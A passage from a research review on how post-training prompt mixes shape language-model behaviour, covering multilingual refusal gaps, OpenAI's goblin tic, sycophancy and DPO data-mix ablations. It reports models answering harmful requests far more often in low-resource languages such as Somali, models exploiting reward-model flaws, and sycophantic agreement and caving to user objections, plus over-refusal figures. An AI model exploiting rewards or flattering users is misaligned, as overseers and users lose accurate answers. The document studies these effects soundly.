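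Outside researchers can't tell which of these explanations is right, because GPT-5.2 is a closed model. They can see its responses but not its training prompts, raters' judgments or internal workings, and they can't retrain it with more Swahili. Comparing it with Gemini doesn't help, since the two models differ in far more than their prompts.

The pattern largely disappears when results are averaged across more models. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) gave 24 models 768 requests in eight languages, most of them about gaining power or taking it from someone else. Individual models refused more in some languages than in others, but the average refusal rate for each type of request differed by at most 5 percentage points between languages.

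Models refused Swahili speakers most often on requests to gain power without taking it from anyone. On the control requests, which didn't involve power, they refused Swahili speakers least often. The languages refused most often also varied by model. If English-heavy safety data affected every model in the same way, the rankings of languages should be more alike. But the developers may have used different prompt mixes, so this variation doesn't rule out an effect of the prompts. Martorell and colleagues also counted responses that didn't engage with the request as refusals, so some Swahili "refusals" may just be confusion.

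### Harmful requests in less common languages

The gap is much more consistent for requests that a model should refuse. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% |

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) extends this to 23 languages. On average, models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text and 43.9% in those with the least.

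The researchers could usually tell from a model's internal activity whether a request in one of these languages was harmful. When they strengthened a signal taken from the well-resourced languages, one model began to refuse such requests more often. The models therefore seem to detect much of the harm without refusing. You'd expect this if pretraining had trained them to detect harm in many languages and safety tuning had trained them to refuse mainly in English. But the study compared finished models, so it can't show that the language of the tuning prompts caused the gap.

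Less English does not always mean fewer refusals, either. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) covers requests to rewrite hateful text politely, which models sometimes refuse because of the hateful words. False refusals were more common in Spanish, apparently because of swear words.

### Teaching refusals in one language

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, varied the language of the training prompts. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed most of the tendency to refuse. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse harmful requests, either in English alone or in 12 European languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to new harmful requests.

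| Training prompts | 8B, six major languages | 8B, six smaller languages | 70B, six major languages | 70B, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The major languages include English, German and Spanish, and the smaller ones include Polish, Slovenian and Latvian.

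Training on English prompts alone restored most of the refusals in every language. The larger model still had some gaps. The biggest was in Slovenian, where it gave harmful answers 19.8% of the time after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone isn't enough. But the 12-language set had 34,668 examples and the English set had 2,889, so the extra data may account for part of the difference.

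They also trained the smaller model on one language at a time, which is a fairer comparison. In 7 of the 11 other languages, the model gave fewer harmful answers after training in English than after training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, it gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. After Latvian training, it also gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests. If a developer can get refusal data in only one language, English looks like a good choice for a model of this kind.

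However, the English-trained 8B model often replied in the wrong language. The share of its responses in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. So a person who asks for something dangerous in Czech may get a refusal in English, which counts as a success on a safety test.

The experiment may also overstate how well a model learns to refuse in other languages from English examples. Meta had already trained the original Llama models to refuse, and the procedure that removed this behavior may have left parts of it intact. A few thousand English examples might have revived refusals that the model had already learned in other languages. Repeating the experiment on a base model would show how much a model learns from English examples without that earlier training. It would also need to measure over-refusal, because every training example rewarded a refusal,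 and a model that became more reluctant to answer in general would look safer in all 12 languages.

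## Do habits learned on one kind of prompt spread to others?

Habits a model learns on one kind of prompt often appear on others, even when the first kind is a small part of its training. OpenAI's models started mentioning goblins in ordinary conversations after a reward meant for one "Nerdy" personality favored creature words. The cause was the reward rather than the number of Nerdy prompts. Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also suggest that rewards and example responses matter more than prompts. There is little evidence on whether training on code makes a model's prose worse.

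### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a Nerdy personality. Choosing it added a system prompt, a fixed instruction before the conversation, that told the model to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewarded responses that suited this personality.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the problem to at least November 2025. Users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked that a check of the model's verbal tics include them. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common.

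Mentions of creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. But a third of goblin mentions appeared in conversations with people who hadn't chosen Nerdy.

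OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not in other responses, so OpenAI also tracked mentions over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, although the reward applied only with it.

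In an invented example, a fivefold increase could take mentions of goblins from 1% to 5% of Nerdy responses, but only from 0.01% to 0.05% of the rest. You'd expect the same proportional increase in both groups if the model had learned a single preference for creature words and applied it everywhere, since in theory a fixed bonus multiplies the odds of rare and common responses by the same factor.

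Reusing the models' outputs probably made the problem worse. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded responses contain the tic, some of those responses become SFT data, and the next model learns the tic by imitation. It found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, as a stopgap, OpenAI told its coding agent Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other animals unless they were clearly relevant.

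The case shows that a reward for one kind of prompt can change a model's behavior on all kinds. We can't tell from it how few prompts are enough, because the 2.5% is Nerdy's share of ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI doesn't give its share of the training prompts. The case also doesn't show that OpenAI used too many Nerdy prompts. If the reward hadn't favored mentions of creatures, the same prompts would presumably have produced a nerdy model that didn't mention goblins unusually often.

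### Why a small share can be enough

In the first section's formatting example, coding and advice prompts pulled the same weight in opposite directions, so the result depended on each type's proportion of the prompt pool. These proportions matter much less when a habit hardly appears in the rest of the pool.

Suppose a reward model has one weight, $w$, for creature words, and learns from 1,000 comparisons. In 25 of them, all Nerdy, one response mentions a creature, and that response wins 73% of the time. In the other 975, neither response mentions one, so $w$ cancels out of the difference between the two scores and these comparisons have no effect on it. The fitted weight is

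$$w = \ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$$

and it would be the same if Nerdy prompts made up half the pool. A smaller slice only makes the estimate noisier. To cancel the preference, a developer would need ordinary prompts on which the creature response loses, but 25 of those would be enough.

Two experiments with known shares fit this reasoning. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) added traits such as goblin mentions, cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence to the tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to show the trait. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they paired a preferred response that had the trait with a neutral one. This was enough to induce every trait on two sets of prompts from outside the tuning data, although how often a trait appeared depended on the trait and the prompts.

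That experiment shows that a small amount of data can create a habit, but not that the habit can spread to other subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether it can. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded good behavior in them, such as honesty and caution. On 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, this model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. On a test of whether models avoid cheating at impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

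The effect also worked in the other direction. When the 5% covered subjects other than health and science, the model improved on health tests. But the new data changed the rewards as well as the prompts. Training a third model on the same health conversations with ordinary rewards would show how much of the effect came from the prompts alone.

### When a habit stays put

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblins in small open models. They had a model answer thousands of ordinary requests, mentioning a goblin in every answer, then trained other models to imitate the answers. Only the system prompt changed between runs. The table shows how often the trained models mentioned goblins.

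| System prompt during training | Same system prompt in use | Other system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen3-4B) | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| A persona (average of three) | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| None at first, then a persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The goblin habit spread widely when models learned it under the generic prompt, but it almost never appeared elsewhere when they learned it under a persona. One persona the team tested used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and the habit mostly stayed within that persona too. So this experiment seems to contradict what happened at OpenAI.

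The last row suggests an explanation. Training without a system prompt gave the models a general goblin habit, which appeared at a rate of about 46% under other prompts. Further training under a persona raised that rate to 68%, although the same persona training on a fresh model had hardly any effect under other prompts. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training and learn partly from earlier models' outputs, so they may have been more like the models in the last row. The experiment also trained small models by imitation, whereas OpenAI's goblins began with a reward, and that might matter too.

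Zhao and colleagues think a model has a default persona that influences its behavior under every other persona, so training that changes the default affects all the others. Across four habits and 15 system prompts, a habit tended to stay more confined to its training prompt when that prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for a Llama model.

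A better prompt mix can keep a habit from spreading to other prompts. When the team trained Qwen3-4B under the generic prompt but mixed in the model's original responses to prompts with no system prompt, the rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, but it remained high under the training prompt, at 62.7%. As with the remedy for over-refusal, the added examples train the model not to apply the habit where it doesn't belong.

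### Do raters reward sycophancy?

People often blame sycophancy on raters who like it when a model agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation on Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four responses. The researchers kept conversations in which the user made a claim, then used a language model to score how much each response agreed with the claim.

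| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with factual claims | 91.7% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Conversations with moral or interpersonal claims | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| Conversations with users' beliefs about themselves | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |
| Preferred response agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

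When one of the two responses was more agreeable, people preferred it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is harmless, since a model should agree with people who are right. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the preferred response was more likely than the rejected one to show it, by about 2 percentage points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

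The mix of claims can't explain why Community Alignment rewards agreement least. Its raters preferred agreement less than raters in the other two datasets did, in all seven combinations of claim type and validity that the paper's main comparison reports for all three. For valid factual claims, the margin in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For false moral claims, the margins were 3.4, 23.4 and −2.3, respectively.

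So something besides the type of claim must matter. The three projects recruited different people, gave them different instructions and showed them different responses. An arena voter may also be judging an answer about a real quarrel, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were paid to think of something to discuss. How people ask also seems to matter, since arena users who made false claims but seemed open to criticism slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

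Raters also favored agreement in all three datasets when two other language models did the scoring. But the scoring is still a weak point, because the models' scores often differed on which response in a pair was more agreeable.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a dataset full of true claims, where agreement is appropriate, might teach a model to agree with false ones too. In a small test of this kind, Zhao and colleagues trained models on 1,000 conversations in which a user correctly worked out the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant praised the answer. The models then confirmed 67% of users' wrong answers under the persona prompt from training and 46% under other prompts. Training may not account for all of this, since an untuned model might also confirm some wrong answers.

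### What trained models do

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the votes, so their audit can't show how the three datasets affect a model. They did run reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using about 31,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. A language model judged the responses using written rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or courtesy, one rubric emphasized the value and another emphasized its opposite.

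Models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. Since the prompts were the same, the difference came from the rubrics. However, the team had picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Another test with 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results.

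In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect by changing the responses. They asked models multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, had a user object, and measured how often the models switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, DPO raised that rate from 12% to 32%.

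The DPO data contained no obvious examples of giving in to an objection. Only 4% of it had more than one turn, and just 11 conversations involved a user correcting a fact. But in about half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote all the preferred responses and a small one wrote all the rejected responses. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection.

When Blank and colleagues trained only on those comparisons, the new model gave in 35% of the time. A model trained on the same comparisons with the preferred and rejected responses swapped gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairs of response-writing models, the more sycophantic the preferred writer was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be. A developer could therefore get very different levels of sycophancy from the same set of prompts.

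The same thing happened with Tülu 3, another open model. Its original DPO data slightly reduced sycophancy. When the team kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new responses, sycophancy more than doubled.

Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. After SFT, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

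Both teams tested OLMo 3, but the size of the effect depended on the test. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful objections, and the model gave in 60.5% of the time before DPO and 63.8% after. Blank and colleagues used a single objection, which more of the models resisted before DPO. If most models already give in to a test's pressure before DPO, the test may miss a loss of resistance to milder pressure.

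Yang and colleagues can't say how much the SFT prompts contributed, because each training stage changed the prompts, the responses and the training method together.

### Do length and formatting spread between tasks?

A direct test would reward long or heavily formatted answers on one kind of task, then measure the length and formatting of answers on another. Bhalla and colleagues came close to this when they added formality and cheerfulness, which are also matters of style. But the 5% of prompts used to teach those traits came from the same general pool as the rest, so we can't tell from their results whether a style learned only on code would appear in personal advice.

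*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for habits that models apply in the wrong place. When a user wrote about what to do if it was sunny, raining or snowing, GPT-5.1 wrote a computer program. Murray and colleagues think the repeated "if" may have triggered this. They argue that developers build training data from separate chunks, and that a model can learn to associate incidental features of a chunk with the behavior that chunk teaches.

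To find such failures, they built a tool that repeatedly rewrites prompts to make a model fail. For Tülu 3, 47% of the tool's final prompts produced unnecessary code, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 4.5 and none for GPT-5.1. These figures measure how easily the tool could find failures, so ordinary users would see far fewer. GPT-5.1 can still fail this way despite its score of zero, since the tool also found the model's answer about the weather.

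Tülu 3's training data is public, and Murray and colleagues traced many of the model's failures to patterns in the SFT data. In these cases, a habit learned on some prompts spreads to others that merely look similar. Adding ordinary prompts with the same surface features might help, even if they barely changed the overall share of code.

*Thinking Leakage* (2026) studies models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning, and reports that further training can make the no-reasoning mode more like the reasoning mode. The change appeared almost at once when models imitated outside examples, but built up gradually with reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that responses with some of the reasoning style earned higher rewards, so the change may be due more to those rewards than to accidental spread.

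Formatting habits might carry over into plain prose. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that models overuse em dashes and formulaic transitions because they learned to structure text with headings and bullet points. This would explain why the dashes remain when a user asks for no formatting. But models could also have learned them from books and articles, which contain many em dashes. Testing the idea would require training models on data that differs only in how much formatting it contains.

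### Did coding make the prose worse?

In January 2026 a developer told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's writing harder to read than GPT-4.5's. Altman replied that "we just screwed that up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it sometimes neglects one thing when it focuses on another.

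Altman's statement is a company's account of its priorities, not an experiment. Neglect could mean fewer writing prompts, less work on the rewards for good prose, or less testing of the model's writing. Altman didn't say that training on code had damaged the writing. If it had, adding more writing prompts might not be enough to fix it.

Reasoning doesn't seem to harm writing in general. *R2-Write* (2026) found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models did better on two writing benchmarks than versions that answer without reasoning first, although the gains were much smaller than in mathematics. However, a model that writes better when it reasons first might write better still if its training had included fewer mathematics problems.

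The effect may also depend on the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on a Qwen3 model and a Gemma 3 model trained with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding code to Qwen3's training improved its coding but did not improve its performance on all tasks. A mix heavy in code and mathematics could therefore harm one model's prose and not another's.

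## What happens when only the mix is changed?

Changing only the mix of prompts usually moves a model's average benchmark score by no more than a few points. Adding prompts on a subject doesn't reliably make a model better at it. In the most detailed experiment, extra coding prompts lowered one coding score by 17 points, perhaps because of the responses that came with those prompts.

### Eleven mixes for Olmo 3

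The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can see which prompts it used. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute chose DPO prompts for a chat model that answers without reasoning first.

They began with a base mix of 100,000 comparisons, drawing the prompts almost uniformly at random from a pool that covers chat, code, math, science, safety and other domains. The exception was WildChat, which they capped at 35% of the mix. ("If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too," they explain in a footnote.)

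They then removed one domain at a time and trained a model on the rest. For code, math and chat, they also increased the domain's share by combining 50,000 comparisons from the base mix with 50,000 from that domain alone.

The institute made its response pairs in two ways. In the first, which Blank and colleagues linked to sycophancy, the large Qwen model's response was always preferred to the small one's, without anyone judging them. In the second, four models, two of them deliberately weak, answered each prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. The best answer became the preferred response and the worst became the rejected one.

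Both methods apply the same rule to every prompt, whether it asks for a sorting algorithm or a poem. Changing the mix therefore doesn't bring in raters with different tastes, as replacing arena votes with crowdworkers' judgments would. But each prompt comes with its own pair of responses, so changing the mix of prompts also changes the mix of responses.

The table shows percentage scores on six of the nine benchmarks that make up the average. HumanEval tests writing short Python functions, LiveCodeBench tests harder programming problems, and MATH tests competition-style mathematics. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and AlpacaEval uses another model to judge answers to general requests.

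| Training | Average | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 66.3 | 56.2 | 70.0 | 13.8 | 82.1 | 29.8 |
| Base mix | 54.3 | 68.1 | 67.3 | 68.5 | 17.0 | 79.3 | 45.4 |
| Without code | 53.6 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 17.7 | 75.8 | 40.6 |
| Without math | 54.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 20.4 | 77.3 | 42.9 |
| Without science | 52.8 | 66.4 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 19.8 | 76.3 | 39.6 |
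| Without chat | 53.1 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 76.3 | 39.3 |
| Without instruction following | 50.3 | 66.1 | 66.3 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 75.2 | 34.8 |
| Without safety | 51.0 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 18.1 | 74.7 | 35.4 |
| Without miscellaneous prompts and those not used in SFT | 48.3 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 74.1 | 31.2 |
| Extra code | 51.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 76.0 | 36.3 |
| Extra math | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 17.5 | 78.4 | 42.6 |
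| Extra chat | 53.0 | 67.0 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 15.6 | 76.9 | 44.7 |

Removing a domain lowered the average in six of seven cases, and adding prompts from one domain lowered it in all three cases. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that every domain is useful but that the best proportions are hard to work out systematically. They then designed nine mixes by hand, which beat the base mix, and chose the one with the best scores. In the final set of about 260,000 comparisons, WildChat supplies 12% of the prompts, well below the cap, and coding collections supply 16%.

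The MATH column shows that a skill can improve without prompts dedicated to it. Preference training raised the score from 56.2% to 67.3% with the base mix, and to 67.2% with the math prompts removed. Some of the other collections may contain a little math, but the math prompts as a group weren't necessary for the gain.

### Why would more code lower a code score?

Extra coding prompts cut the HumanEval score from 68.5% to 51.7%, but LiveCodeBench rose slightly, from 17.0% to 18.0%, so more code didn't simply make the model worse at coding. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance could easily move a score by several points, but it probably doesn't explain a 17-point drop.

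Ettinger and colleagues' explanation is that DPO trains the model on the contrast between the two responses to a prompt, so the prompt's subject doesn't determine what the model learns. If both responses contain a correct program and the preferred one has more comments, the model learns to write more comments.

They have good evidence that contrast matters in general. Their first attempt at GPT-judged pairs used answers from models that were nearly all strong, and the trained model averaged 55.4. Making sure to include weak models raised the average to 56.3, and using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. With both changes, HumanEval rose from 71.5% to 75.2%. However, the mixing runs didn't vary the contrast within coding pairs, so they don't show that weak contrast caused the drop.

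Another possible reason is that the model had already learned to code during SFT. It scored 70.0% on HumanEval before preference training, and none of the 11 mixes improved on that. But other preference data took a similar SFT model from 69.3% to 75.2%, so there was room to improve. Having little left to learn would also explain a flat score better than a 17-point drop. Ettinger and colleagues offer only the contrast explanation.

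The rest of the table suggests a broader cause. Removing the safety prompts lowered HumanEval scores slightly more than adding code did, though safety prompts seem unlikely to teach a model Python. HumanEval and AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, also rank the 11 preference-tuned models in the same order.

Something general therefore seems to have changed, perhaps how the models formatted their answers. On HumanEval, a program has to extract the code from each answer and run it, so a change in formatting could lower the score without any loss of programming skill. This is only a guess from the pattern of scores, and reading the failed answers would help check it.

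### Pairs that teach the intended skill

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a similarly surprising result for an earlier model. Its developers had a model write prompts about math, code and precise instructions from the viewpoint of invented personas. They made most of their comparisons by having GPT-4o rate responses from several models. The math and code comparisons did not improve the scores they were meant to raise, and they slightly lowered the average score.

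The comparisons about precise instructions improved scores on IFEval, the benchmark they targeted. To make each comparison, the team took a prompt with several constraints, had GPT-4o relax one, and used the answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response. That answer broke the original constraint, so the chosen and rejected responses differed mainly in whether they obeyed it.

The team also added constraints to ordinary prompts, used its standard method to make the pairs, and kept the pairs whose preferred response obeyed the constraints. This raised the IFEval score by only about one point. Both sets of prompts were about following constraints, so the difference supports the contrast explanation, although the prompts weren't identical.

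Training on coding comparisons can also improve a model's coding. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five public datasets with the same training settings. One dataset, which contained only code, raised a Llama model's HumanEval score from 57.9% to 70.7% and a Qwen model's from 72.7% to 84.5%. They suggest that the better response in these pairs is easy to recognize because of flaws such as syntax errors and missing features in the other.

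The code-only data lowered Llama's score on a set of science questions from 55.0% to 45.1% but hardly changed Qwen's. A pool that is badly skewed for general use can therefore harm one model and barely affect another. But the five datasets differ in their responses and labels as well as their prompts, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the mix than the Olmo 3 runs.

### More data doesn't always help

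Ettinger and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and adding more data either didn't help or lowered them. Scores on a mathematics competition hadn't leveled off by then. The best mix may therefore depend on the total amount of data, because some skills can stop improving or get worse at a size where others still benefit from more comparisons.

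New prompts seem to help more than new pairs for old prompts. Tulu 3 started with 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general requests, and expanded the data to 383,000 pairs by reusing each prompt with different responses. Training on the larger set worked about as well as training on the original. Adding comparisons with new prompts improved several scores, and prompts the model hadn't seen in supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better than ones it had.

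This fits the Olmo 3 table, where removing the miscellaneous prompts and those not used in SFT lowered the average the most. But more than half of that drop comes from HumanEval alone.

Small adjustments to the mix make less difference. *Tulu 3* lists 14 mixes, with average scores between 60.5 and 62.3. Two of them appear to contain the same collections but score 62.27 and 61.25. If they do, over half of the range can arise without changing which collections are in the mix. The best mix also depended on the model's size. The 70-billion-parameter version used about 83,000 WildChat prompts that the 8-billion-parameter version left out.

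Djuhera and colleagues built their own mix, UltraMix, by keeping high-quality comparisons from all five datasets. An early version did worse on instruction following than the best of the original datasets. Llama's average rose from 54.2 to 55.4 after they added 17,000 math and code comparisons, and then to 56.0 after they added 3,000 about finding information and reasoning.

The second gain looks large for 3,000 added comparisons, and it may not come from them alone. The paper reports that the share of information-seeking prompts rose from 33.4% to 38.7% in this step, but adding 3,000 comparisons to 187,000 can't raise the share that much. Either the percentages are wrong or the mix changed in some other way.

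### Changing only the reinforcement learning prompts

RLHF allows a cleaner test than DPO because a developer can keep the reward model fixed and change only the prompts that the chat model answers during training. The translated-prompt experiment with Aya did this for languages.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) changed only the subject mix of the prompts, using Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Before RLHF, Tülu 2 solved 46% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, a math benchmark. After RLHF with a large reward model and prompts from GSM8K's own training set, it solved 62%. With general prompts from UltraFeedback, it solved 58% at best, so matching the prompts to the test helped, but most of the gain didn't require it.

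A smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with math prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. The researchers suspect that it scored answers to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately. This is the problem of missing coverage again, so adding the prompts you care about can make results worse if the reward model hasn't learned to judge the answers.

The team then tried to make a better general assistant by adding math and coding prompts to UltraFeedback while keeping the total at about 61,000. Each cell below gives the score with UltraFeedback prompts first, then with the new mix.

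| Reward model | GSM8K | Coding | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 53.0 → 54.5 | 47.7 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 61.9 |
| 13B, trained on several datasets | 51.0 → 50.5 | 46.8 → 43.8 | 61.6 → 60.9 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 58.0 → 56.5 | 47.3 → 48.4 | 62.8 → 62.4 |
| 70B, trained on several datasets | 51.5 → 52.0 | 46.1 → 44.9 | 61.8 → 61.1 |

Math and coding scores each rose in two cases and fell in two, and the average fell slightly every time. The researchers think UltraFeedback was already varied enough to cover both subjects, so the new mix mostly took prompts away from other tasks.

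That explanation doesn't seem enough to account for how far an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's scores fell. The same change of prompts lowered its overall average from 65.8 to 58.9 and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The training run may have become unstable, as Nvidia's runs often did when the RLHF prompts were unlike the reward model's training data. If so, the scores fell because the new prompts were unlike that data, and a mix closer to what users ask could lower them for the same reason.

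### Which prompts within a subject?

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) added 5 million new prompts to a pool of 1 million and saw no improvement (*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Their reward model scored responses to about 90% of the new prompts higher than a reference answer. But when they read the responses, they found that many were worse and had exploited flaws in the reward model.

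The researchers then kept only the 10% of new prompts whose responses had the lowest rewards, adjusting for differences between subjects. This helped, but keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results. They also changed the training order, starting with code, then adding math, and finally using everything.

Together, the two changes raised the larger model's average on a hard set of tests from 34.0 to 35.4. Most of the gain came from the selection, which raised the average to 35.1 without the change in order. Human evaluators preferred the new model overall, scoring it 67.6 against 64.4 (p = 0.01). Their scores for creative writing rose from 52.1 to 54.6, which could be chance (p = 0.09), but there was no sign that starting with code had harmed the writing.

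*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also found that difficult prompts helped most. At one stage of reinforcement learning on math, training on 2,200 hard problems led to a score 2.6 points higher on a competition test than training on the full set. Two prompt pools with the same share of math can therefore have different effects if their difficulty differs.

In reinforcement learning, training on prompts about one subject can also improve skill in another. In the same project, training a 7-billion-parameter model only on math raised its LiveCodeBench score by 6.8 points on one version of the test and 3.5 on another.

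### Does mixing subjects cost anything?

*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) ran reinforcement learning with math and chat prompts in ratios of 1 to 9, 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. Math scores rose steadily with the share of math, but chat scores had no simple relationship with the mix. Models trained on a mix consistently did worse than the best specialist in each subject. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) found a similar gap for a Qwen model trained on four subjects at once, though it was smaller for code.

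Ettinger and colleagues got better results from mixing when they trained their reasoning model. Training on exact instructions alone improved IFEval but lowered the AlpacaEval score. Training on a mix of subjects did about as well on IFEval and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The mixed run earned lower rewards during training, and they suggest that mixing may have kept the model from exploiting the reward.

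The order of prompts can matter even when the share of each kind stays the same. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on science before math harmed both subjects, while the reverse order was relatively good for both. Mixing the two made the results more stable. A full description of a prompt mix therefore needs to include when each kind of prompt appears in training, as well as its percentage.

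### Two models from the same log

A comparison of prompt pools can easily become a comparison of responses if different models wrote the responses in each pool. This happened with two models that Zheng and colleagues trained on parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. HighQuality-7B, trained on responses from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, scored 6.03 on MT-Bench, and Upvote-7B, trained on responses from open models, scored 5.86.

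Zheng and colleagues blame the open models' answers, but the prompts probably differed too, because visitors could choose which model to talk to for some of these conversations. Users' votes also helped select the data for Upvote-7B, so their tastes shaped that dataset and not the other. HighQuality-7B also learned from longer conversations, with roughly 730 tokens each compared with 490 for Upvote-7B, and from more text overall (33 million tokens compared with 19 million).

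Any of these differences could produce a 0.17-point gap. As with the arena-data experiment, isolating the effect of the prompts would require one model to write new answers to all of them. The two sets would also need to be the same size.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a model can solve problems or win comparisons judged by another model. The Olmo 3 mixing table has no column for refusals, even though preference training can change them a lot. After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo chat model refused 51.5% of disguised harmful requests, down from 83.5%, and answered 99.6% of harmless look-alikes, up from 86.9%. Two mixes with the same average score could therefore produce models that refuse very different things.

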